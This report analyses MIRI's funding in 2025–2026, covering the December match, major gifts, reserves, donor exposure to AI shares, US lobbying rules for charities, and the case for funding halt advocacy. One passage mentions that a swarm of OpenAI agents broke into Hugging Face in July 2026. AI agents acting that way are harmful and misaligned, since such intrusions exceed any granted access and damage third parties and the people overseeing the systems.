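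The real margin may also have been much smaller than $200,000. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million in January 2026. It later added cheques that donors had mailed before the deadline, employers' matching gifts and other payments that arrived in the first quarter of 2026. Under SFF's default rules, a gift qualifies only if the charity receives the money before the deadline. If SFF applied those rules strictly, the late payments did not count toward the match, and MIRI could have lost some of Tallinn's money if one or two large gifts had fallen through.

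MIRI could receive matching money for gifts that the match did not prompt. SFF counts gifts that donors had already planned or promised, even if the donors had never heard of the match, provided the money arrives after SFF announces the pledge. A supporter who gave $10,000 every December could do so again and unlock another $10,000. This would benefit MIRI but would not serve Tallinn's aim of attracting new money.

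Tallinn would have kept any unclaimed matching money, and he gives tens of millions of dollars a year to other groups concerned about AI. If he had passed the money on to one of them, a gift that unlocked $10,000 for MIRI would have cost that group $10,000. The match would then have been a real gain for a donor who thought MIRI was by far the best of these groups, but would have added little for one who rated them about equally.

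### Weak cryptocurrency markets

MIRI noted in a footnote that it had historically received substantial support from people with cryptocurrency during boom years. Cryptocurrency markets were down through much of the last quarter of 2025, which MIRI thought "may have reduced that channel of giving" compared with past fundraisers.

The cryptocurrency downturn could easily explain why donations, excluding the match, fell about $400,000 short of the 2017 level. Gifts of cryptocurrency had nearly stopped after the 2017 boom, and two or three gifts like those of 2017 would have closed much of the gap in 2025.

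MIRI has not said how much of the 2025 money came in cryptocurrency, though, so outsiders can't measure the effect. The remark also can't explain why MIRI missed its target, because MIRI had based the target on its budget, not a forecast of donations. Donors would have had to give twice as much as they did in 2017, at the height of a boom, to supply the $4.4 million.

Donations other than cryptocurrency had probably grown since 2017, when they came to about $850,000. MIRI raised more than that from other sources in 2025 unless over half of that year's donations were in cryptocurrency, which seems unlikely in a weak market. This is a better sign for an organisation with a large payroll than another windfall would have been, because these donors' ability to give depends less on cryptocurrency prices.

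With the $3.4 million, MIRI could expect reserves of about $13.4 million, enough for 20 months of its planned spending. It was still about $2.6 million below its target and expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but in January a donor contacted MIRI and offered to cover the rest.

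## The $12.9 million given in early 2026

The donor who contacted MIRI in January gave $2.9 million and has stayed anonymous. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts on 8 June 2026. Together they came to almost four times what the December fundraiser had raised, including Tallinn's match.

The anonymous donor offered the money so that MIRI would reach its $6 million target. MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in donations by then, so with the match it was about $2.8 million short. After MIRI added late cheques and employers' gifts, the total, including this donor's gift, came to $6.3 million. The gift also spared MIRI much of the fundraising it had planned for 2026.

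A gift that fills a gap can change what earlier gifts achieved. If the December donors had given $500,000 more, the gap in January would have been about $2.3 million. The anonymous donor might then have given $500,000 less if the aim was only to complete the target, and the extra December money would have added nothing to MIRI's reserves. But a weaker fundraiser might have put the donor off altogether. MIRI has not described the offer in enough detail to tell how the donor would have responded to a different total.

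MIRI mentions no restriction on either gift. It also doesn't say whether the anonymous donor is the cryptocurrency investor who gave in 2017 and 2021.

### Two donors and about 350 others

Between the start of the fundraiser and the Moskovitz gift, MIRI raised about $16.3 million.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
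| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | $1.6 million | 10% |

Two people gave 79% of the money. In 2021, two donors also gave about 79% of the year's contributions, one in MKR tokens and the other, Buterin, in ether. The turn to advocacy brought in 195 new donors, but MIRI still depended just as heavily on two of its donors.

The fundraiser's donors could not support MIRI at its present size. Their $1.8 million would pay for less than three months of an $8 million annual budget. If MIRI repeated the fundraiser every year with the same match, it would raise $3.4 million a year and still need $4.6 million more. Moskovitz's gift would cover that shortfall for a little over two years.

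Spread over two years, the gift would cover about 63% of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's grants, which came from the same fortune, were due to cover roughly 60% in 2020 and 2021, so MIRI again depends on that fortune to about the same degree. That fortune has now supplied about $24.8 million for MIRI's own work, compared with $16.6 million from the anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

Large gifts may also discourage small ones. MIRI suspected that some supporters decided in 2019 that it needed their money less. If many who read about the $10 million decide the same, MIRI will depend even more on the next large donor.

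### How long the money lasts

MIRI had expected to start 2026 with $10 million in reserves, not counting the fundraiser. Adding the $16.3 million gives $26.3 million, or about 3.3 years of spending at $8 million a year. This total doesn't subtract what MIRI has spent since January.

MIRI wrote that the gifts and the fundraiser had "roughly tripled" its reserves. By its published figures, the reserves grew to about 2.6 times their previous size. MIRI spent about $560,000 more than it forecast for 2025, so the reserves may have started slightly lower, but the multiple would still be only about 2.7. To triple, they would have had to start at about $8.2 million, so MIRI probably rounded up.

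The anonymous gift was enough to bring MIRI to its target of two years' reserves. Moskovitz's gift added another 15 months. MIRI was already in no immediate danger of closing, so the gift mainly let it plan further ahead and hire with more confidence.

### A personal gift and a staff recommendation

MIRI credits the $10 million to Moskovitz by name. It does not mention Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) or Good Ventures, his and Tuna's foundation.

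The couple separated their money from the staff who advise them. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), Stanford University's centre for the study of philanthropy, that they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create a separate project rather than hire their own foundation staff at Good Ventures. That project eventually became Coefficient Giving. They always intended its research and recommendations to be available to other donors too. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from people other than the couple.

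When Coefficient Giving recommends a grant, its staff investigate the recipient and propose an amount, and a donor decides whether to pay. The organisation has usually published some explanation of its grants. Open Philanthropy's page on the 2019 grant to MIRI named its committee as the grant investigator, and MIRI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

A personal gift needs none of these steps. Moskovitz could have made his after long study or after one conversation, and his advisers could have encouraged it or advised against it. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the gift that Coefficient Giving's staff now favour MIRI, or that they turned MIRI down and Moskovitz overruled them, because the staff may never have considered funding it.

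The separation is not complete, because Moskovitz also chairs the organisation. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, in October 2025, he said that he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers on AI without having time to argue his side. This was part of his reason for stepping down as Asana's chief executive. He did not say what the disagreements were about, or whether any concerned MIRI.

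### What Moskovitz has said about the pace of AI

Moskovitz does not appear to have given a public reason for the gift, but he has spoken about AI in general.

He told Stratechery that he had at first dismissed the danger as science fiction. He had assumed that developers would keep a powerful system off the internet and turn it off if anything went wrong, but connecting it to the internet was the first thing they did. In the days of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, he thought such systems couldn't do mathematics and would never scale. He later checked his predictions and found that they had been completely wrong. By 2025 he expected very powerful AI soon.

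Moskovitz argued that the better way to go fast was to go slow, "or at least slower than we are". He expected AI to cause something "pretty bad" and thought the reaction would hurt both Asana and the AI companies. This is partly a business argument for caution. MIRI argues for a halt because of the risk of extinction, so its argument would hold even without a backlash.

In the same interview, Moskovitz distanced himself from those who wanted a pause, calling them a subgroup of effective altruists and saying he was "not on that letter". He said Yudkowsky made a lot of very confident statements, and he thought Open Philanthropy had been more measured. About three months later, he gave MIRI $10 million.

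Moskovitz spoke more bluntly in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. He was one of its earliest investors and had been a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes his statement to the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its leading rivals should slow down.

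A slowdown falls short of the international halt MIRI wants. A person could support MIRI because they agree with its whole programme, because they think its warnings make a moderate slowdown more likely, or because they value its governance research. Moskovitz's public statements are compatible with all three reasons and do not show which, if any, applied to him.

### Fortunes that depend on AI companies

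Many AI safety groups rely on a few rich donors, some of whom also own stakes in AI companies. MIRI can be criticized for this too, since two of its funders, Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested in Anthropic.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gave Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as an example of the problem. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which expects much of the next wave of charitable money to come from AI shares. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming a "derivative" of how investors valued them.

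The criticism is that a group may soften its views to avoid offending a donor who owns AI shares. A sharp fall in those shares could also leave the group without money, even if its donors respect its independence.

The worry about influence is fairly weak in MIRI's case, because the halt it campaigns for would hurt any donor who owns AI shares. The worry is stronger for a group that advises AI companies or tests their products, because a favourable report from it could help the companies sell more.

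According to the article that Jacobine quoted, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. This answers the charge of personal greed, but the nonprofit will have billions of dollars more to give away if Anthropic does well than if it does badly. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't follow where the money goes.

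Ben Thompson, who interviewed Moskovitz for Stratechery, raised a related objection, that anyone who gave effective altruists millions of dollars was enabling all of them, including those whose proposals were unworkable. Moskovitz replied that there is no single effective altruist organisation, that effective altruists disagree with each other, and that he and Tuna fund particular groups for particular work. His gift to MIRI gives this reply some support. MIRI's leaders are more confident and more radical than he has been in public, so he probably does not fund only groups that agree with him.

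The worry about timing is harder to answer. If AI shares fell because governments had agreed to a halt, MIRI would need less money. But shares could also fall because interest rates rose or customers were slow to pay, while AI systems kept getting more capable. MIRI's donors would then be poorer while, by MIRI's reasoning, the danger was still growing.

If MIRI still keeps most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, the same fall could reduce them along with its donors' wealth, because AI companies and their suppliers make up a large part of the American stock market.

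Donors concerned about AI lost a major fortune in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous effective altruist at the time. Pearl (2026), in *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*, wrote that the collapse had dismantled one of the movement's leading institutions. MIRI had little exposure to it. Its list of contributors shows $132,226 from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which is less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave.

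One remedy is to find more donors. Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Klemin's newsletter for it pointed readers to an article by two of its leaders on why AI safety needs more philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving has since emphasized serving other donors, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that it would advise major donors free of charge. More donors would make any one of them less important, but they would offer less protection if most held AI shares or all relied on the same advisers to choose where to give. MIRI is unusual in drawing on people who chose separately, since Moskovitz gave personally and Tallinn's money came through SFF's recommenders.

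MIRI's reserves also protect it from donors' displeasure for a time, but donors will gain influence as the reserves shrink.

### Money from AI share sales

Anthropic's share sale has raised hopes of much more charitable money. The company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In a September interview with Semafor's editor-in-chief, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, estimated that new AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

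MIRI's annual budget is about one five-thousandth of $40 billion, so a tiny share of the money could transform its finances. But the total is a poor guide to how much MIRI will get. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the $300 million outside donors gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendation over about two years went to global health. Donors who made their money at an AI company also have an obvious reason to hesitate before funding a campaign against what the company is trying to build.

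Some of them may still be sympathetic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community or from effective altruism, but the relationship has since soured. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. MIRI has noted that more than a thousand employees and some AI chief executives have called for a possible slowdown. Those who own shares might donate to MIRI, although people who want a slowdown do not necessarily support a halt.

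The value of the pledges is also very uncertain. Nolan reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Five percent of the company would be worth about $88 billion at the first-day price and $50 billion at $1 trillion. A charity that had budgeted for a fixed share of the pledges at the first-day price would already have had to cut its plans by more than 40%.

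None of this explains the gifts of early 2026. Moskovitz gave his $10 million about ten months before the share sale, and he had made his original fortune at Facebook.

### MIRI's position at the end of 2026

MIRI has not published its reserves for late 2026, so the table estimates them from its earlier figures. It starts from $26.3 million and leaves out investment returns and any other gifts during the year.

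| Annual spending | Left at the end of 2026 | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million, MIRI's median budget | $18.3 million | 2.3 |
| $10 million, the upper end of its projections | $16.3 million | 1.6 |

MIRI can therefore stay above its two-year target if it grows as it expected, but not if it grows as fast as it thought possible. In June it wrote that the new money would make it much more confident about hiring and "enacting ambitious plans", but it didn't give a new budget or say how many people it would hire. It will have to find another large donor sooner if it spends more of the gift on permanent staff.

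By early December 2026, MIRI did not seem to be in a hurry to ask for donations. None of the six latest posts on its updates page was a fundraising appeal. They included a memo on Chinese statements about AI governance, another on whether people could simply unplug a rogue AI agent, and an offer of 1,000 free electronic copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If MIRI spent $8 million a year and received no new income, its reserves would fall below the two-year target in about April 2027.

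## What a charity owes its donors when its work changes

A donor who gave to MIRI because of its mathematical research may feel let down by its advocacy but have no grounds for a legal complaint. US law requires a charity to follow its charitable purposes and the terms of each gift, but not to continue the work that attracted the donor.

### What the law requires

State law sets most of the rules on gifts. MIRI is a Georgia corporation that operates in California, so either state's law could matter.

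An unrestricted gift, such as one for general support, belongs to the charity. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* defines such money as available for "any purpose in performing the primary objectives of the organization". The directors decide how best to pursue those objectives.

A purpose restriction binds the charity. If a donor gives $50,000 for a summer school in mathematics, the charity can't use it to hire a press officer, even if the directors come to think that would do more good. Georgia and California have both adopted a model law, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which lets the donor agree in writing to a change. A court can also change the purpose if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, but not merely because the charity prefers another use.

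Once a time restriction expires, the charity can use the gift as general funds, unless the donor also specified a purpose.

A charity's written appeal for money can also restrict how it uses the gifts. The model law counts such an appeal among the documents that can set a gift's terms, and California requires charities to use contributions for the purposes they declared when asking. An appeal that says "Give to our fund for two new researchers" ties the money to researchers, but one that describes the charity's current research and then asks readers to support the charity probably doesn't.

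In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that states may sue fundraisers for fraud if they mislead donors about how their donations will be used. A charity that honestly planned to do research and changed its plans years later has not deceived its donors in this sense.

State attorneys general are the main enforcers of the rules on how charities use donations. A donor who made an unrestricted gift usually can't sue over how the charity spent it, though a donor with a written agreement has a better chance.

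### MIRI's published gifts

MIRI's accounts list the restricted money it held at the end of each year. The figures below come from its *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) and its report for 2025.

| Restriction | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | $11,085,297 | $8,585,297 | $6,085,297 | $0 |
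| AI Impacts | $489,315 | $416,870 | $166,395 | $2,399 |
| AI safety retraining | $5,400 | $5,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $0 | $0 | $0 | $192,911 |

At the end of 2022, just before the advocacy began, about 96% of the restricted money was restricted only in when MIRI could spend it. None of the rest was for MIRI's own alignment research. The $5,400 for retraining was presumably left over from Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, and MIRI was still keeping it separate five years later.

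The time-restricted money was the anonymous investor's MKR gift, which became available in yearly steps until 2025. MIRI announced no other restriction on it, and the accounts are consistent with this, since they list gifts for particular purposes separately. Buterin's gift of ether the same month surprised MIRI, so MIRI is unlikely to have promised him anything specific in return.

Open Philanthropy called its 2020 grant to MIRI general support and said MIRI planned to use the money for "ongoing research and activities" related to reducing risks from advanced AI. Even if this were a binding promise, "activities" could easily include advocacy. The grant also covered only 2020 and 2021.

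Private terms could change this assessment. A gift agreement can name a purpose, require progress reports, or let the donor cancel later payments or recover unspent money if the charity changes direction. Emails exchanged before a gift might also matter. Charities rarely publish such documents, and nothing MIRI or its donors have published suggests that MIRI broke an agreement.

The purposes MIRI lists on its tax returns cover its new work, but in its accounts for 2025 it still says that it pursues its objective through "research and study of the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". It spent more than twice as much on outreach as on research that year. The description in the accounts doesn't restrict how MIRI can use anyone's gift, but it could mislead a donor who relied on it.

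### What counts as lobbying

A 501(c)(3) charity may not take part in election campaigns at all, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) explains. It may lobby, within limits. For charities that choose the spending limits described below, federal tax regulations define two kinds of lobbying:

- Direct lobbying is communicating a view on specific legislation to legislators, their staff or other officials who help to shape it.
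- Grassroots lobbying is communicating a view on specific legislation to the public and encouraging people to act on it, for example by calling their senators.

A proposal can count as specific legislation before anyone introduces it as a bill. If MIRI drafted a law and urged congressional staff to support it, that would probably be direct lobbying. But the legal definitions exclude much of what people ordinarily call lobbying.

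| Activity | Usually lobbying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A book arguing for a halt to superintelligence | No | It makes a general argument and doesn't ask readers to press for a specific law |
| A television interview about the danger | No | The same reason |
| Publishing a draft treaty | No | A treaty counts as legislation only once a US representative starts negotiating it |
| Advising an agency on a regulation | No | Regulations are not legislation |
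| Urging a senator to vote for a bill | Yes, direct | It gives a legislator a view on specific legislation |
| Asking newsletter readers to call senators about a bill | Yes, grassroots | It asks the public to act on specific legislation |

Whether something counts as lobbying can depend on the details. An interview becomes grassroots lobbying if the guest tells viewers to call Congress about a particular bill. A research paper can reach a conclusion about a bill without counting as lobbying, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly and doesn't directly urge readers to act.

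Without these narrow definitions of lobbying, MIRI could not do its present work as a 501(c)(3) charity. Its outreach in 2025 cost about seven times what a charity of its size may spend on lobbying under the limits below. Its advertising costs rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025, the year the book came out. An advertisement that only tells people to buy a book is not lobbying, even if the book argues for a change in the law.

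### The limit on lobbying

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has two ways of judging whether a charity lobbies too much. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does, and the law doesn't say how much is substantial. A charity that exceeds this limit can lose its tax exemption. If it does, the IRS can tax it 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year, and can impose the same tax on managers who approved the spending knowing that the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

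A charity can instead choose the expenditure test by filing a short form. *Nonprofit Legislative Speech* (2012), a law review article, notes that this test sets limits only in dollars. Lobbying by unpaid volunteers therefore uses little of the allowance. Under the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $8 million a year on its charitable purposes, the size of MIRI's 2026 budget, has the following limit.

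| Spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $6,500,000 | 5% | $325,000 |
| Total: $8,000,000 | | $550,000 |

Up to a quarter of MIRI's estimated $550,000 lobbying limit, or $137,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. The exact limit could be slightly lower, because the calculation leaves out investment management and some fundraising costs, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. A charity's overall limit stops rising at $1 million, which it reaches when it spends $17 million a year.

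A charity that exceeds the lobbying limit in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess. If MIRI spent $650,000 on lobbying in a year when it spent $8 million in total, it would owe $25,000. It would risk its exemption only if it spent too much on lobbying over a four-year period.

MIRI filled in the part of its 2024 return for charities that have chosen the expenditure test. All the lobbying it reported for that year was direct and used 12% of its limit. The return shows limits for 2023 and 2024 but zeros for 2021 and 2022, which suggests that MIRI first chose the test for 2023, the year its advocacy began. MIRI spent $289,634 on lobbying over 2023 and 2024, about a third of its combined limits.

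A member of MIRI's communications team told Roko in 2024 that MIRI's charitable status limited its work in Washington. The dollar limit on lobbying can't have been much of an obstacle that year. The staff member may have been thinking of the ban on campaigning, or MIRI may have been avoiding anything that came close to breaking the rules. These figures predate the book, so MIRI may have lobbied more since.

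### What foundations and donor-advised funds may support

A private foundation, such as the Thiel Foundation, is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company. Federal law heavily taxes the money foundations spend on lobbying, including grants they earmark for it. But a foundation can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. The charity can then lobby within its own legal limit without the foundation owing the tax.

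A foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying. If MIRI planned a $500,000 project with $60,000 of lobbying, a foundation could safely grant up to $440,000, the cost of the non-lobbying work.

These rules depend on MIRI remaining a public charity, for which it needs to get at least one-third of its support from the public. Its share was 66% on the 2024 return. Very large gifts can reduce the share because most of the money from any one big donor doesn't count as public support. Moskovitz's $10 million could do this unless MIRI can exclude it as an "unusual grant", as it apparently did with the two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021.

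A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor puts money in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends grants. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes the final decision. It can make a general support grant to MIRI, as it can to any other public charity. A grant earmarked for lobbying would count as the sponsor's own lobbying, so sponsors have reason to refuse one.

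The law rarely stops a funder of MIRI's research from giving general support to its advocacy. A foundation whose charter allows it to fund only scientific research would be an exception. Individuals who give their own money, such as Moskovitz, aren't subject to the rules for foundations.

### A donor from 2019

Suppose somebody gave MIRI $1,000 in December 2019 because they admired its mathematics, and set no conditions. MIRI was free to spend the money on advocacy. It is harder to say whether it should have, and it isn't clear how much of the gift was left by the time it turned to advocacy.

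According to ProPublica, MIRI had net assets of $8.6 million at the end of 2019. If it spent its oldest money first, it had used up the $1,000 gift by about February 2021, long before the advocacy began. If MIRI's money was one mixed pool, roughly a third of the gift remained at the end of 2022. And if MIRI would have spent as much on research without the gift, the donor in effect added the full $1,000 to the reserves that later paid for advocacy. Each method is reasonable but gives a different answer, so a moral rule that depends on tracing the money won't settle much.

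MIRI could spend what was left of a gift for mathematical research on advocacy. The donor presumably cared about mathematics as a way to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI's leaders had concluded that their research was not going to prevent one, and paying for it anyway would have wasted the money. But the donor may have trusted MIRI's judgement about mathematics and not about politics. Soares had written in 2018 that outreach was not MIRI's comparative advantage. The donor might also think a halt to AI development would do harm, in which case the gift would pay for something they oppose.

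Asking donors for consent would spare MIRI from guessing what they want. The 2019 fundraiser had only 259 recorded donors, so MIRI could have emailed most of them in an afternoon. But some donors wouldn't reply, and others gave anonymously. If MIRI took their silence as refusal, it would have to leave money idle during what it considers an emergency. Taking silence as consent would make the request a notice with a chance to object, which still seems better than nothing. A charity that asked permission for every change of plan would also lose the flexibility that is the main benefit of general support.

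A charity must use its assets for charitable purposes, so it generally can't refund a completed gift just because the donor is disappointed. A donor who had deducted the gift might also have to report the refund as income. A refund still seems the most generous option, and MIRI could have afforded it, since the whole 2019 fundraiser raised about $600,000, less than a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2023. But the donor's money had probably already paid for some of the research they wanted.

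MIRI could instead have passed the money to researchers who were still doing the mathematics. This comes closest to what the donor wanted, and it avoids the legal problem if the money goes to another charity or pays for charitable research. MIRI already funds individual researchers, and its 2024 return lists $119,058 in such grants. The members of the agent foundations team, which left that year, were obvious people to fund. But MIRI would be paying for work its leaders no longer expected to succeed in time. The donor may also have relied on MIRI to choose which research was worth doing, and might not want to support the same people without MIRI's judgment.

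For a $1,000 gift made three or four years earlier, a clear public notice seems enough. MIRI published one in January 2024, and it had admitted in December 2020 that its main research programme had failed. For a large, recent gift that the donor had plainly made for research, MIRI should ask the donor before spending it on advocacy and offer to send the unspent part to researchers if the donor objects.

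People who gave in 2023 have a stronger complaint than the donor from 2019. MIRI received $278,992 in ordinary contributions that year, when it had begun its advocacy but had not yet announced the new strategy. Some of these donors probably guessed from Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* that MIRI was changing, and may have given for that reason. Any who still thought they were mainly funding mathematics could have decided differently if MIRI had told them sooner.

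## Should funders of the research fund the advocacy?

The law lets a foundation that paid for MIRI's research give general support to its advocacy, and about 155 earlier donors gave again in December 2025. Whether others should do the same depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The funder supported the research in order to lower the risk of human extinction.
2. Alignment research will not succeed in time.
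3. A halt to the development of superintelligence is attainable enough to matter.
4. MIRI is good at arguing for one.

A funder who accepts all four has a strong but not conclusive reason to pay for the advocacy, since another group might do more with the same money and a campaign can do harm.

### What the funder was trying to do

Most of MIRI's large funders probably gave because they were worried about extinction. Donors who simply liked the mathematics can keep paying for it elsewhere, since MIRI's former agent foundations researchers continued their work independently.

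The harder case is a funder who wants to prevent extinction but also cares strongly about how to do it. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) wrote that transformative technology could make the future vastly better than the present. He rejected the goal of keeping the world much as it is, but thought that some kinds of technology do far more good than others and that people must choose between them deliberately. A funder with these aims could readily support alignment research, which tries to make AI safe without stopping it. Advocacy for a halt could conflict with those aims, because a halt would delay AI's benefits along with its dangers, and governments could enforce it only by monitoring computing much more closely.

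MIRI's governance team has tried to limit these drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt that lasts only until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, and people would keep access to today's safe AI applications. The drawbacks of such a delay are small to someone who agrees with MIRI that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, but they matter much more to someone who puts the danger at 2%.

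### Whether alignment research can still succeed

Yudkowsky publicly gave up on the research well before MIRI announced a replacement. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called it obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. MIRI expressed much the same view in earnest when it announced its new strategy in January 2024.

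While MIRI has turned to advocacy, its former institutional funder, Coefficient Giving (previously Open Philanthropy), is putting large sums into research. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that had started only the month before, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving leads the group, which does alignment research. The commitment is about 11 times the total of Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to MIRI, and would fund MIRI at its 2026 budget for 20 years.

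Resolution receives a base of $108 million from Coefficient Giving, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory, so a team with strong researchers and a lot of computing could work far faster than academics do. It also prefers theory because there are more ways to tell whether the work is right. A mathematician can check a proof step by step, but a researcher who keeps adjusting a model until it scores well on a safety test may still have an unsafe model.

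AI's recent record in mathematics supports the claim about speed. In June 2026, MIRI pointed its readers to a staff memo on an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. But a correct proof about an AI system is useful only if its assumptions fit the system a company actually builds. Dewey had this doubt about MIRI's theory in 2017, and producing proofs faster doesn't resolve it. Resolution plans experiments alongside the theory, which may help.

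The size of the grant doesn't show that Coefficient Giving expects alignment research to succeed. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2017 although its programme officer saw about a 10% chance that the theory would help significantly. Resolution, which believes superintelligence might arrive within a few years, describes its purpose as making progress on alignment or finding out what makes it hard. If Resolution finds serious obstacles, MIRI could use them as evidence for a halt.

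The two organisations' forecasts may therefore be more alike than their responses to them. MIRI concluded that research would probably fail and looked for another plan. Coefficient Giving can believe that research will probably fail and still fund it, if each grant improves the odds of success enough.

Other funders also still consider alignment research worth funding. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project and made its first 60 awards. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million contribution to the project.

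A funder has reason to prefer advocacy if the next million dollars would do more there, even if research isn't hopeless. Research would still be needed if advocacy succeeded, because a halt without it would only postpone the danger. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development, partly so that alignment research could keep up. A funder who hopes for a halt therefore has a reason to want some researchers at work when it begins.

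### Whether a halt is attainable

MIRI has never presented a halt as likely. In the communications strategy that followed its turn to advocacy, MIRI (2024) wrote that persuading governments worldwide would not be easy but that it believed this was "the most viable path".

MIRI has argued at more length that a halt is necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report by its governance team, compares four futures:

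- Countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI work, and then halt it.
- The United States races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide.
- Governments regulate lightly, much as they do now.
- Countries hold each other back with threats of sabotage.

The report finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every future but the first. A reader can accept this and still think governments won't agree to halt, in which case the money might do more good if spent on making one of the other futures less dangerous.

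Congress paid considerably more attention to AI risk during 2026. In April Senator Bernie Sanders told an online forum that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. In September lawmakers demanded action after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) called his resignation the latest catalyst. At the end of that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, warned a Senate subcommittee that companies were racing to hand AI research over to AI.

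Recent headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* include a new dialogue on AI between the United States and China and an accord that six AI companies signed with the White House. The Center for American Progress, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, has urged Congress to act on automated AI research through a special committee of both houses. These steps all fall well short of a halt, but they come from people with power or close to it, and they make a halt look less remote than it did in January 2024.

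Time may also be short. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. If he is right, a donation made now has about two years to contribute to an international agreement before the chance that this has happened reaches 50%.

How much credit a funder should give to partial results depends on how far the funder accepts MIRI's central claim that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. On this view, a law that requires incident reports matters only if it brings a shutdown closer. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning on where to give, also wants a global ban but is less certain than MIRI that weaker rules would fail. He thinks whistleblower protection could raise concern about the danger,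 and that monitoring chips would make a later shutdown more feasible. A funder who agrees with him can count many more outcomes as successes, so the case for advocacy is easier to make.

### What the book achieved

The book, which made the bestseller list, is the best evidence of MIRI's skill at persuasion. According to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*, *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible named it among the best books of 2025. By June 2026 it was on sale in seven other languages. Its endorsers included the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the economist Ben Bernanke and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. This suggests that MIRI can reach people who agree on little else.

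A place on a bestseller list is evidence that many people bought a book. It is weaker evidence that they finished it or were convinced, and almost no evidence that they then asked a government for anything. An endorsement shows that one person thought the book worth reading, and some people endorse books they only partly agree with.

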